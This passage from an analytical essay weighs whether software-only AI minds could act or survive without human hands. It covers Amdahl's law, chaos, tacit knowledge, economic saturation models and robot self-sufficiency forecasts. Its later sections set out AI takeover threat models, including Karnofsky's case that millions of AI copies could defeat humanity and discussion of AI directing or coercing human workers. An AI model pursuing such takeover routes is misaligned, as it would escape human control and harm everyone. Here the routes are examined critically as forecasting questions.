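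That variety was limited to what Ginkgo's engineers had prepared. GPT-5 could order thousands of mixtures from the ingredients on the machines, but it couldn't unblock a pipette or try a substance that nobody had loaded. Nobody has prepared the town's well in this way. An engineer would first have to install valves, sensors and spare pumps that a distant mind could use, and that equipment would then do much of the repairer's work.

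In the biology laboratory that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, two assistants would have to provide what Ginkgo's machines and staff provided here. Skilled assistants may be able to do this, but in a randomised trial with models from mid-2025, AI advice did not make novices significantly more likely to complete a series of laboratory procedures. GPT-5 also had permission from a company that wanted the experiments to succeed. Suppliers and laboratories can ask unknown customers who they are and what the work is for, and can refuse their orders.

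## What more thinking cannot speed up or replace

A software-only mind with willing helpers and a laboratory's permission may still have to wait. A mind that diagnosed Dutton's worn impellers in a second would have waited 13 weeks for the new pumps, as the town did.

In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that clever enough thinking will solve a problem, which overlooks the time that experiments take. *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, argues against an instant "Singularity", in which machines smarter than people improve themselves and then solve every technical problem within days. Kelly thinks such machines may well exist by 2045, but he expects little to happen on the day after they appear. Finding out how cells age takes experiments on cells, which live at their own pace, and even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's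 would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts such limits but reaches a far more hopeful conclusion. He imagines millions of copies of a software mind that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body but can use every interface open to a person working remotely. He says it would be held back by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as law and habit, and the laws of physics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add to this list the knowledge that organisations never write down. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, whereas Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within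 five to ten years.

Most of these limits apply equally to agents with bodies. The repairer couldn't have sped up the pump factory either. The limits matter here because faster and better thinking is the main way a software mind might make up for its lack of hands, and they determine how much it can compensate.

### What a wait costs

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to a project that is partly thinking and partly waiting. If waiting takes up a share w of the original time, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

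speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of which are spent waiting for deliveries, chemical reactions or drying concrete. Thinking ten times faster cuts the other 70 days to seven, so the project takes 37 days and runs 2.7 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the 30 days of waiting, for a speed-up of 3.3 times. Going from ten times faster to infinitely fast saves only a week, while halving the wait would save 15 days, so a mind that already thinks fast should work on shortening the wait.

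Under Amdahl's law, faster thinking can speed up a project by at most 20 times if waiting takes up 5% of it, and by only 1.1 times if waiting takes up 90%. The law assumes that the project's steps stay the same, but a better thinker may find different steps.

### Ways to wait less

By thinking more, a mind can choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but it can't always do without them. Suppose a pump has exactly one of eight equally likely faults, and each test takes a week. Checking the faults one at a time can take seven weeks. If each test instead rules out half of the remaining faults, finding the fault takes three weeks. No choice of yes-or-no tests can guarantee an answer in two weeks, because two yes-or-no results can distinguish only four cases.

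Amodei argues that a shortage of good ideas has held biology back more than the length of experiments has. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that the same few people often make several of them. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. He says biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. He infers that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times more often.

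The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because finding out what CRISPR does took part of the 25 years. Researchers noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but did not show that these protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, in an experiment that exposed bacteria to viruses. It is also easier to recognise a neglected clue in hindsight.

A mind can also run many trials at once, as GPT-5 did in Ginkgo's laboratory. Its rounds of experiments still had to follow one another, because each set of designs depended on earlier results. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another in this way, so scientists could pursue many of them in parallel. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt. Parallel trials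 also need more equipment and materials, so they save time only if these are available.

Better ideas can shorten clinical trials. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than existing ones, and a small effect is hard to distinguish from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Amodei notes that mRNA vaccines for COVID received approval in nine months. A larger effect helps less when it takes decades to appear, as with a drug against ageing, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

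Simulation might replace some experiments. Kelly replies that a simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but checking that the two agree still takes the real cell's time. Protein folding tests both positions. In the scenario that Kelly mocked in 2008, a new superintelligence worked out within hours how proteins fold, ordered proteins by email, and had a self-assembling machine within days. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, can now predict the shapes of most proteins quickly and accurately, so computation did replace much laboratory work. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and it has not led to a self-assembling machine.

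A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, though not around physical laws such as the speed of light, so they disagree mostly about how long this will take. Neither a list of present delays nor the mere possibility of an undiscovered shortcut can settle that question.

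### How much a mind can infer from little data

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people greatly underestimate what a mind could learn without further experiments. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over about six weeks they deliver half a megabyte of data. Physicists work out that the pattern is probably a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and a second message ten years later supports this. Humanity eventually concludes that it lives in a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens, tricks them into giving it internet access, and gets an unsuspecting alien to mix vials that arrive in the post. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

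Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there are limits, since one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability and carries no information about anything uncorrelated with it. The first limit is loose, because 20 ideal bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million.

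In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that video frames are far from ideal bits. Once a few frames have shown that the apple falls at a constant acceleration, the next thousand add almost nothing. The frames also contain no sign that masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure this kind of force between objects on Earth, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The webcam footage would also look the same if the apple were falling inside an accelerating spaceship. The blogger illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without any law of gravity, so anyone who had deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong.

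Yudkowsky claimed only that the mind would consider the theory, not that it would be sure of it. That claim is hard to refute, since a mind with enough computing power could consider every simple theory. But before the mind can rely on a theory, it needs to know which one is true, and that requires evidence that favours one theory over another.

The same problem arises at the well if a worn impeller and a partly blocked intake would produce exactly the same flow readings. The mind could study those readings for years without learning which fault the pump has. It can still use general knowledge, such as how often each fault occurs in pumps of that age, and work out which new measurement would distinguish the two faults. But someone or something has to make that measurement. A commenter on the story at Overcoming Bias made the same point: a video of a falling rock seems to contain no information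 about human psychology.

Even in the story, the humans have to wait decades for more pictures and a million years for instructions on how to reply, no matter how much they think. Their speed gives them time to prepare, so they need very few exchanges with the aliens. A software mind might have the same advantage over the people it deals with, but it takes effect only when the outside world responds.

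### Systems that nobody can predict far ahead

A mind could know the laws of a system perfectly and still be unable to predict what the system will do. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. A small initial error ε grows roughly as

error at time t ≈ ε · e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast nearby paths separate. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some size Δ, it lasts for a time of about

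T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε)

If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, and a million times more precisely by about 20. More computing power alone helps even less, because it doesn't improve the measurement. Amodei gives the motion of three bodies under gravity as an example, and concludes that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can now.

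Even if a mind could infer the law of gravity from a few frames of video, as Yudkowsky argues, it still couldn't say where three stars would be in the distant future. A law can be simple enough to guess from little data, but predicting that far ahead also requires the exact state of the world, which has to be measured.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that some human affairs are also inherently unpredictable. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiments do not refute the prediction about persuasion, since people often give to charity willingly.

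An agent can sometimes control a system it can't predict. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can keep some chaotic systems on a regular path, because a controller that keeps measuring can correct each error while it is still small. Similarly, a town with a large enough storage tank doesn't have to predict the hour at which demand will peak. A software mind could recommend building the tank, but somebody would still have to do the construction.

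### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later restatement of his argument, Kelly lists experience, data and creativity among the things besides intelligence that solve problems. Much of what people learn from experience is never written down. A utility's staff may know that one valve sticks in cold weather, or which supplier answers the phone on a Sunday. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit in this way, so AI systems can't learn it just by reading. Developers may have to learn by trial and error in each industry, and for complex tasks in each organisation. Privacy rules and business secrets make those lessons harder to share.

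A software mind can gain some local knowledge by questioning staff, reading old messages and watching work through cameras. It may notice patterns that the staff have missed. But people can't always explain what they do, and records don't cover faults that haven't happened yet. A repairer from another town also starts without this local knowledge, but has the advantage of learning it on site by doing the work.

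The reverse problem is getting skill from a mind to a pair of hands. Hong and colleagues tested this with 153 laboratory novices in the randomised trial mentioned earlier, reported in February 2026. Of those who could use mid-2025 language models, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The result suggests that written advice doesn't quickly turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

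However, the trial was poorly suited to detecting small or moderate benefits. The percentages amount to about four people against five, so one person's luck could have removed the difference. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain that too. The comparison group could also search the internet, so the trial measured what the models added to ordinary searches, not the value of guidance in general. Newer models may give better advice, and a mind that watched the work live could correct mistakes that a novice would not think to mention. An experienced technician would also need much less explanation than the novices did.

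### Laws, budgets and habits

Dutton's emergency declaration removed the delay for bidding, but no declaration could have made the factory build the pumps faster. People can agree to remove an institutional delay, unlike a physical one, but getting them to agree may take longer than the physical work.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these delays are often large and sometimes justified. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself in hours to play chess better than any human, because losing a practice game harms nobody. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of similar practice and improvement, because each expansion of their testing put people at risk. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why such caution is sensible. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,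 so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the sepsis first.

Habits are slow to change even where safety isn't at stake. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rearranged buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures predate the agents of 2026, which can finish longer tasks alone, so they are better evidence that people can have access to AI without using it much than of how much they use it now.

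A capable software mind could help redesign a factory, negotiate with its owner and train its workers, which weakens the historical comparison with electricity. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that gradual early effects would not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. In a later guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, and that their argument would hold even if such systems improved themselves. They also think society should keep some of these limits in place. A mind willing to break the law could avoid part of the delay, which is one reason Amodei counts legal constraints as limits only on an AI that respects them.

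### When thinking can replace physical work

Amdahl's law assumes that thinking can't replace waiting. Economists use a more general measure, the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input to production can replace another. Suppose physical work becomes 1% more expensive relative to thinking. If producers respond by using 0.5% more thinking per unit of physical work, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 2% more, it is 2.

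The standard formula that keeps this elasticity constant is known as the CES production function. With equal weights on physical input P and intelligence I, output Y is

Y = (½P^ρ + ½I^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(P·I). *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) illustrates that middle case with newsletters that AI writes but people still have to check and edit.

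Now fix physical input at 1 and increase only intelligence, starting from 1:

| Elasticity | Output at 10 times the intelligence | Output at 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited intelligence at most doubles output, while at an elasticity of 2, output grows without bound. Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter in practice.

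Amdahl's law is a special case of this formula. The formula gives exactly the speed-ups of the 100-day project when the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights are 0.3 on physical input and 0.7 on intelligence. The equal weights in the table correspond to a project that spends half its time waiting.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model the whole economy as two sectors. The physical sector includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual work, while the intelligence sector covers everything people can do without being present. Each sector combines labour with its own kind of capital, and workers can move between the two. AI can replace people throughout the intelligence sector, but the economy needs both kinds of output, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between them. Each addition of AI therefore raises total output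 by less, and the gain eventually falls towards zero. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare this limit to baseball, where even an infinitely clever batter would miss balls that were out of reach or too fast.

The paper supports its model with evidence of diminishing returns. Research productivity has fallen by 8% to 10% a year across many fields, and information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at its peak. A Danish study found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. These findings are consistent with saturation, but also with other explanations. Easy discoveries may have run out, firms may have been slow to reorganise, and the early chatbots may not have been good enough.

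No one has measured the elasticity that matters most in the model, as Kording and Marinescu say. They borrow 0.6 from estimates of how capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites the same research, which gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, but warns that it concerns traditional capital, not AI. *AI and jobs* (2025), a literature review, adds that the elasticity for a whole economy may reveal little about how AI replaces labour within a firm or sector. Even a good estimate of how AI replaces labour would not be enough, because the model needs the elasticity between thinking and physical output, whoever or whatever supplies them. Within the range of 0.5 to 0.7 alone, the ceiling in the table varies from 2 to 5.

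The model's simulations also hold fixed how much each unit of physical input can accomplish. If a software mind designs a pump that lasts twice as long, a town needs half as many replacements, which raises the physical ceiling. AI might also increase the supply of robots, which affects whether software minds could survive without human labour. The saturation model is therefore a good guide to what extra thinking can do with existing equipment, but a much weaker one once people or machines have built something better.

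### How much work needs no physical presence

The share of jobs that people can do remotely roughly indicates how much work a software mind could do without hands. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman classified American occupations by their tasks, ruling out those that require, for example, working outdoors or operating vehicles. They concluded that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Kording and Marinescu cite a higher figure, that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic.

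Kording and Marinescu's estimates of physical employment vary with the definition. About 30% of American workers need to use their feet or legs, 34% do not use a keyboard, and 44% have manual occupations. The keyboard measure leaves out surgeons who type up notes, although Kording and Marinescu count surgery as physical. People who can do a job remotely also may not do it as well that way. Kording and Marinescu cite research showing that American school districts that taught online during the pandemic had significantly worse results.

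The share of jobs that can be done remotely overstates what software can do alone, because people who work from home may depend on colleagues on site. For example, an engineer may read a pump's telemetry at home and send a technician to fix it. The share also understates what software can do, because it leaves out the hours of planning and paperwork in many on-site jobs that software could take over. Software that did all the paperwork for a team of repairers would give them more time for repairs, even though none of their jobs would count as remote.

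A job that needs no hands can still be too hard for a particular program. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. At the launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Much stronger models have come out since, so that score is only a baseline. The projects consisted entirely of digital files, so a lack of hands did not cause the failures. More capable software could fix them without any change to the physical world.

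## Whether software minds could survive without human hands

Holden Karnofsky has argued that having no hands would matter little to software minds if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he set aside why such minds might turn against people and asked whether they could win. His argument has five steps:

1. Someone builds a software mind that can do what a person working remotely can do, and no more.
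2. Creating such a mind takes far more computing than running it, so its makers can immediately run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money and rent more computers, until there are billions of them.
4. If a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet tried to bring down civilisation using only the internet, we would be right to worry.
5. The software minds would be in the same position, so their lack of bodies would not protect us much.

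The number of copies comes from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Karnofsky assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used to train one mind could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. That many copies would equal roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If running a copy took a hundred times more computing, there would be three million.

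Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, replied to Karnofsky in a comment under his own article on Understanding AI. Lee asked how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would build an army. He argued that a large factory would need a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. On an uninhabited island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport. Lee conceded that a superintelligent AI might think of something he couldn't. His objection also has less force if people have already put AI in charge of robots and weapons, which Karnofsky thinks they may do because it is profitable.

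Both men are discussing reach, and the comparison with another planet works for that purpose, but it leaves out a difference in self-sufficiency. The people on the other planet have their own farms and power stations and would carry on if everyone on Earth died, whereas the software minds run on computers that people on Earth build, power and repair. Even the growth in Karnofsky's third step relies on people, who run the factories that make the extra computers.

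### What the minds would have to do for themselves

Cotra turned this dependence into a milestone for forecasters. In January 2026 she proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that people should argue less about whether "artificial general intelligence" had arrived and ask when there would be a self-sufficient AI population. She meant a set of AI systems and their supporting machinery that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

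Just to keep running, the systems would need robots to maintain and eventually replace their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies on the same hardware, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and put up new buildings and power sources. They would also have to build and repair the robots that did this work. Over the longer term, they would need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

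Survival would depend on how much of this work was already automated, as well as on knowing how to do it. If people still ran the power stations by hand when they all died, a mind that could have run them through robots might not get the robots built in time. Cotra accepts that her milestone depends on deployment. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

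In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three levels of automation for any industry. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce anything at all without people, "parity" when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. No major industry has reached even adequacy; today's tractors, for example, would not run without farm workers.

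Software minds that could make their own chips and power would not necessarily survive, because they would also have to make enough of both. If chips last five years, a population must replace a fifth of them every year to stay the same size. If its robots could make only half the replacements it needed each year, the population would gradually die out, even though it could make chips without human help.

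Cotra thinks AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so automating chip and power production would mainly require deploying them widely and building enough machines for them to operate. Her forecast for self-sufficiency therefore depends on software progressing rapidly first.

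### Robots that have to last

Cotra and Lee debated the forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the editor Clara Collier in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years.

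Part of the disagreement is about whether the main problem with today's robots is their hardware or their software. Cotra leans towards software. If she is right, better AI would make existing humanoids useful, and manufacturers would only have to build more of them. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind the human body, particularly the hand, for much the same reasons as Rodney Brooks. Collier mentioned that engineers might get round this by giving robots senses that people lack, as they did when they gave self-driving cars lidar. Lee later conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps if people first redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

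Lee's argument about durability is harder to answer. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well when he saw them six years before the debate, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common. He suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back, though he doesn't know exactly why.

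Repairs matter even more when no people are left to do them. Suppose a robot works for seven days between breakdowns, and each repair takes one day of another robot's labour, including the labour needed to make the parts. Repairs would use a seventh of the robots' working time. If each repair took more than seven days of labour, the robots couldn't keep themselves running. Building more robots wouldn't help, because each new one would need more repair work than it could do.

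Lee doesn't rule out a technical solution but thinks it may take decades. Human tissue repairs itself, while steel and plastic do not, so robots as durable as people may require a different kind of technology. Cotra finds it plausible that self-sufficiency will come from such a technology. She imagines very intelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This would avoid the problems with humanoids but require discoveries that nobody has made yet.

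### Chip plants and remote mines

Even a durable robot has to know what to do. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge before any such disaster, because automating the work is profitable. The systems may also be good enough at learning to start with the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would make a chip plant much more profitable, because he expects machines already do most of the routine work and people are there mainly to fix things. Cotra and Collier reply that chipmakers can't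 meet the demand for AI chips, and that America lacks trained staff for new plants. But if each new plant needs experts whose knowledge is hard to write down, their work will be both the most valuable to automate and the most difficult.

The supply chain also extends beyond the chip plants. Lee points out that people climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and work in mines all over the world. If a robot can do only 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be there to do the rest. Collier observes that companies have less reason to train an AI for a small job far up the supply chain than for one in a chip plant. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most such jobs together, much as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at around the same time.

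Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that a few remaining human tasks would hardly slow an automated economy down. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the last one. This is a good point about growth, provided that the workers can get to where the task is, but it doesn't help a population that has to survive without people. If production requires the twentieth task and no machine can do it, the economy stops once there are no people left to do it.

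### How many people the machines still need

Even without becoming fully self-sufficient, AI systems could come to need fewer people. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI population going takes tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't dispute this. Cotra suggests that a future AI population with millions of robots might need only thousands of people, to do the odd jobs that robots couldn't. Lee expects the number to be far higher because those jobs are scattered, although he doesn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

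Both think that AI might direct a human society before it could survive without one. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee says this could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, but he estimates that it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Cotra cares about the exact number because it affects security. AI systems that needed millions of people would have to win over or control much of society, whereas a small group of defectors or coerced workers might be enough if the systems needed only a few hundred.

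### From directed workers to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the growth of physical production into three stages. They treat the society of cameras and earpieces as the first stage of a much faster transformation.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and the AI gives each of them advice as they work and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make each worker about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, while people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together, these gains give 12, which they round to 10. The threefold gain is optimistic because it comes from comparing average firms with the best ones, some of which may have better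 machinery or other advantages that advice can't reproduce. Another reason for caution is that the laboratory novices gained so little from the models of mid-2025, though Davidson and Hadshar have much more capable systems in mind.

The first stage would greatly increase the reach of software minds but leave them as dependent on people as before. Software minds could become self-sufficient only in the second stage, when robots and other machines replace human physical labour, including the labour of making more robots. Factories of different machines would make one another's parts and could together reproduce the whole system, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

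In the third stage, very small machines would take over, because small things are quicker to build. Some bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought infers from these examples that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* thought this far too slow for superintelligent designers, since they need not be limited to what evolution achieved. Living things show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but not that machines which copy themselves that fast could also build chip plants. Davidson and Hadshar accept that such machines would need either instincts or instructions to make anything more complicated than themselves.

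### When a robot has paid for itself

Forethought estimates that at the start of the second stage, the number of robots would double in about a year, compared with six years for the world's most recent doubling. One of the two methods behind the estimate calculates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another.

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot under expert AI control could work day and night, which triples its output, and would be twice as productive per hour as an average worker. It would therefore do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000 per robot, the payback time is:

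100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

They then correct this figure because it treats factory space as something to rent. A robot population that doubles must also double its factories. If a factory's owner normally spreads its cost over ten years, but the factory has to pay for itself in one, the cost of using it rises tenfold. Let f be the share of the robot's cost that goes on factories, and T the doubling time in years. In units of $100,000, the robot has paid for its replacement when:

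2.4T = (1 − f) + 10f/T

If factories account for a fifth of the cost, T is about 1.1 years. If they accounted for all of it, T would be about two years. Building quickly also costs more. New factories now take one or two years to build, but a five-month doubling time would require finishing them within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the two corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then reduce it to about a year or less, because perhaps half of a robot's present cost pays for human thinking that AI could do cheaply.

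Their other method, in which they have more confidence, uses the rate at which factories produce things of value. American manufacturing uses about $5.4 of physical capital for every $2.6 of value it adds in a year, which suggests that capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one year. However, at the end of an appendix they put the first doublings at "a few years", so the note doesn't give a single consistent figure.

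The payback calculation also leaves out Lee's problem with repairs. A robot that spent half its time out of order would earn $120,000 a year, and the simple payback time would double to ten months before counting the cost of the repairs. The $240,000 is also based on today's wages. As robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall, and the same robot would take longer to pay for itself in money, even if its physical output stayed the same.

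### The rest of the economy has to grow too

Binder avoids the problem with prices by asking how fast all the machinery of an economy could reproduce itself. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If a steel mill needs electricity, a power station needs turbines and a turbine factory needs steel, all three have to grow together. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts he published in 2026, he calculates that a fully automated economy with today's production methods would take between nine months and 1.2 years to double if it reinvested everything. If people consumed some of the output, doubling might take 1.2 to 2.2 years.

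A robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The economy as a whole grows much more slowly because it also has to reproduce its mines, buildings and power stations. In Binder's model, making robots and computing free would shorten the doubling time by only about a month. In the series, a tenfold increase in these costs lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to about 18, although he claims in his newer article that such an increase would not significantly affect growth.

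An economy would also need time to change what it produces, since today's makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder measures the economy's size by its energy production and finds that, with realistic building times and savings, the first doubling would take about four to five years and the next roughly half as long.

Binder's result supports Forethought's estimate of one year, but the two are not fully independent. He and a colleague suggested the factory method to Davidson and Hadshar, and Davidson commented on his series. Both analyses also assume that machines can already do everything. Binder acknowledges that predictions of slow growth may be right if full automation never comes. His tables therefore don't address Lee's doubt that full automation will come soon. They suggest that if robots ever became able to do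 every job at a reasonable cost, the remaining wait might be years rather than generations.

### What the robot counts show so far

Lee said he would change his mind if humanoid robots became numerous, cheap and easy to repair faster than he expects. Their numbers are growing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a total of over 22,000, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who put the figure at over 40,000 from China alone.

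The trend is easy to overrate. Denain and Rivière note that most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Each robot also needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the world makes enough of the scarcest kinds for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly reach five to ten million a year by the end of 2030. Lee gives 100 million robots as the minimum for replacing people. Building that many would take a decade at a steady ten million a year, or about three years if output kept doubling annually after 2030.

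There is less evidence on durability. Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had started making its Optimus humanoid on a production line, but Elon Musk said reliability was still a central obstacle, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. Tesla is keeping this year's robots in-house for testing. The article also reports that a humanoid made by Figure worked for 11 months at a BMW plant, which is the kind of record Lee would want to see. It doesn't mention how often the robot broke down or who repaired it.

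Lee would take rapid progress in specialised robots, without many humanoids, as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra would count any automation of the AI supply chain in her favour, whatever the robots look like. A factory in Shanghai already uses robotic arms to install memory cards in servers, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. On Cotra's view, this means AI needs people for one fewer job, while Lee's view emphasises that people still have to repair the arms.

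Cotra would also like a graph of how robot hands are improving, and says that a standstill in general-purpose robot control over the next couple of years would lead her to forecast a later date for the robot route. Most of all, she wants someone to go through the whole AI supply chain and count how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. Repeating the count every year would show whether the number of people still needed, which she and Lee now guess is in the tens of millions, is falling towards thousands.

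## What many connected copies gain, and where the gain stops

Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of software minds counts every copy as another worker. Training a human repairer takes years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once a software mind has learned the job, its operator can start another instance with the same skills in minutes, if a computer is free to run it. A thousand copies can repair broken pumps in a thousand towns at the same time, but it is less clear what the other 999 would add if only one pump were broken.

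### A firm made of copies

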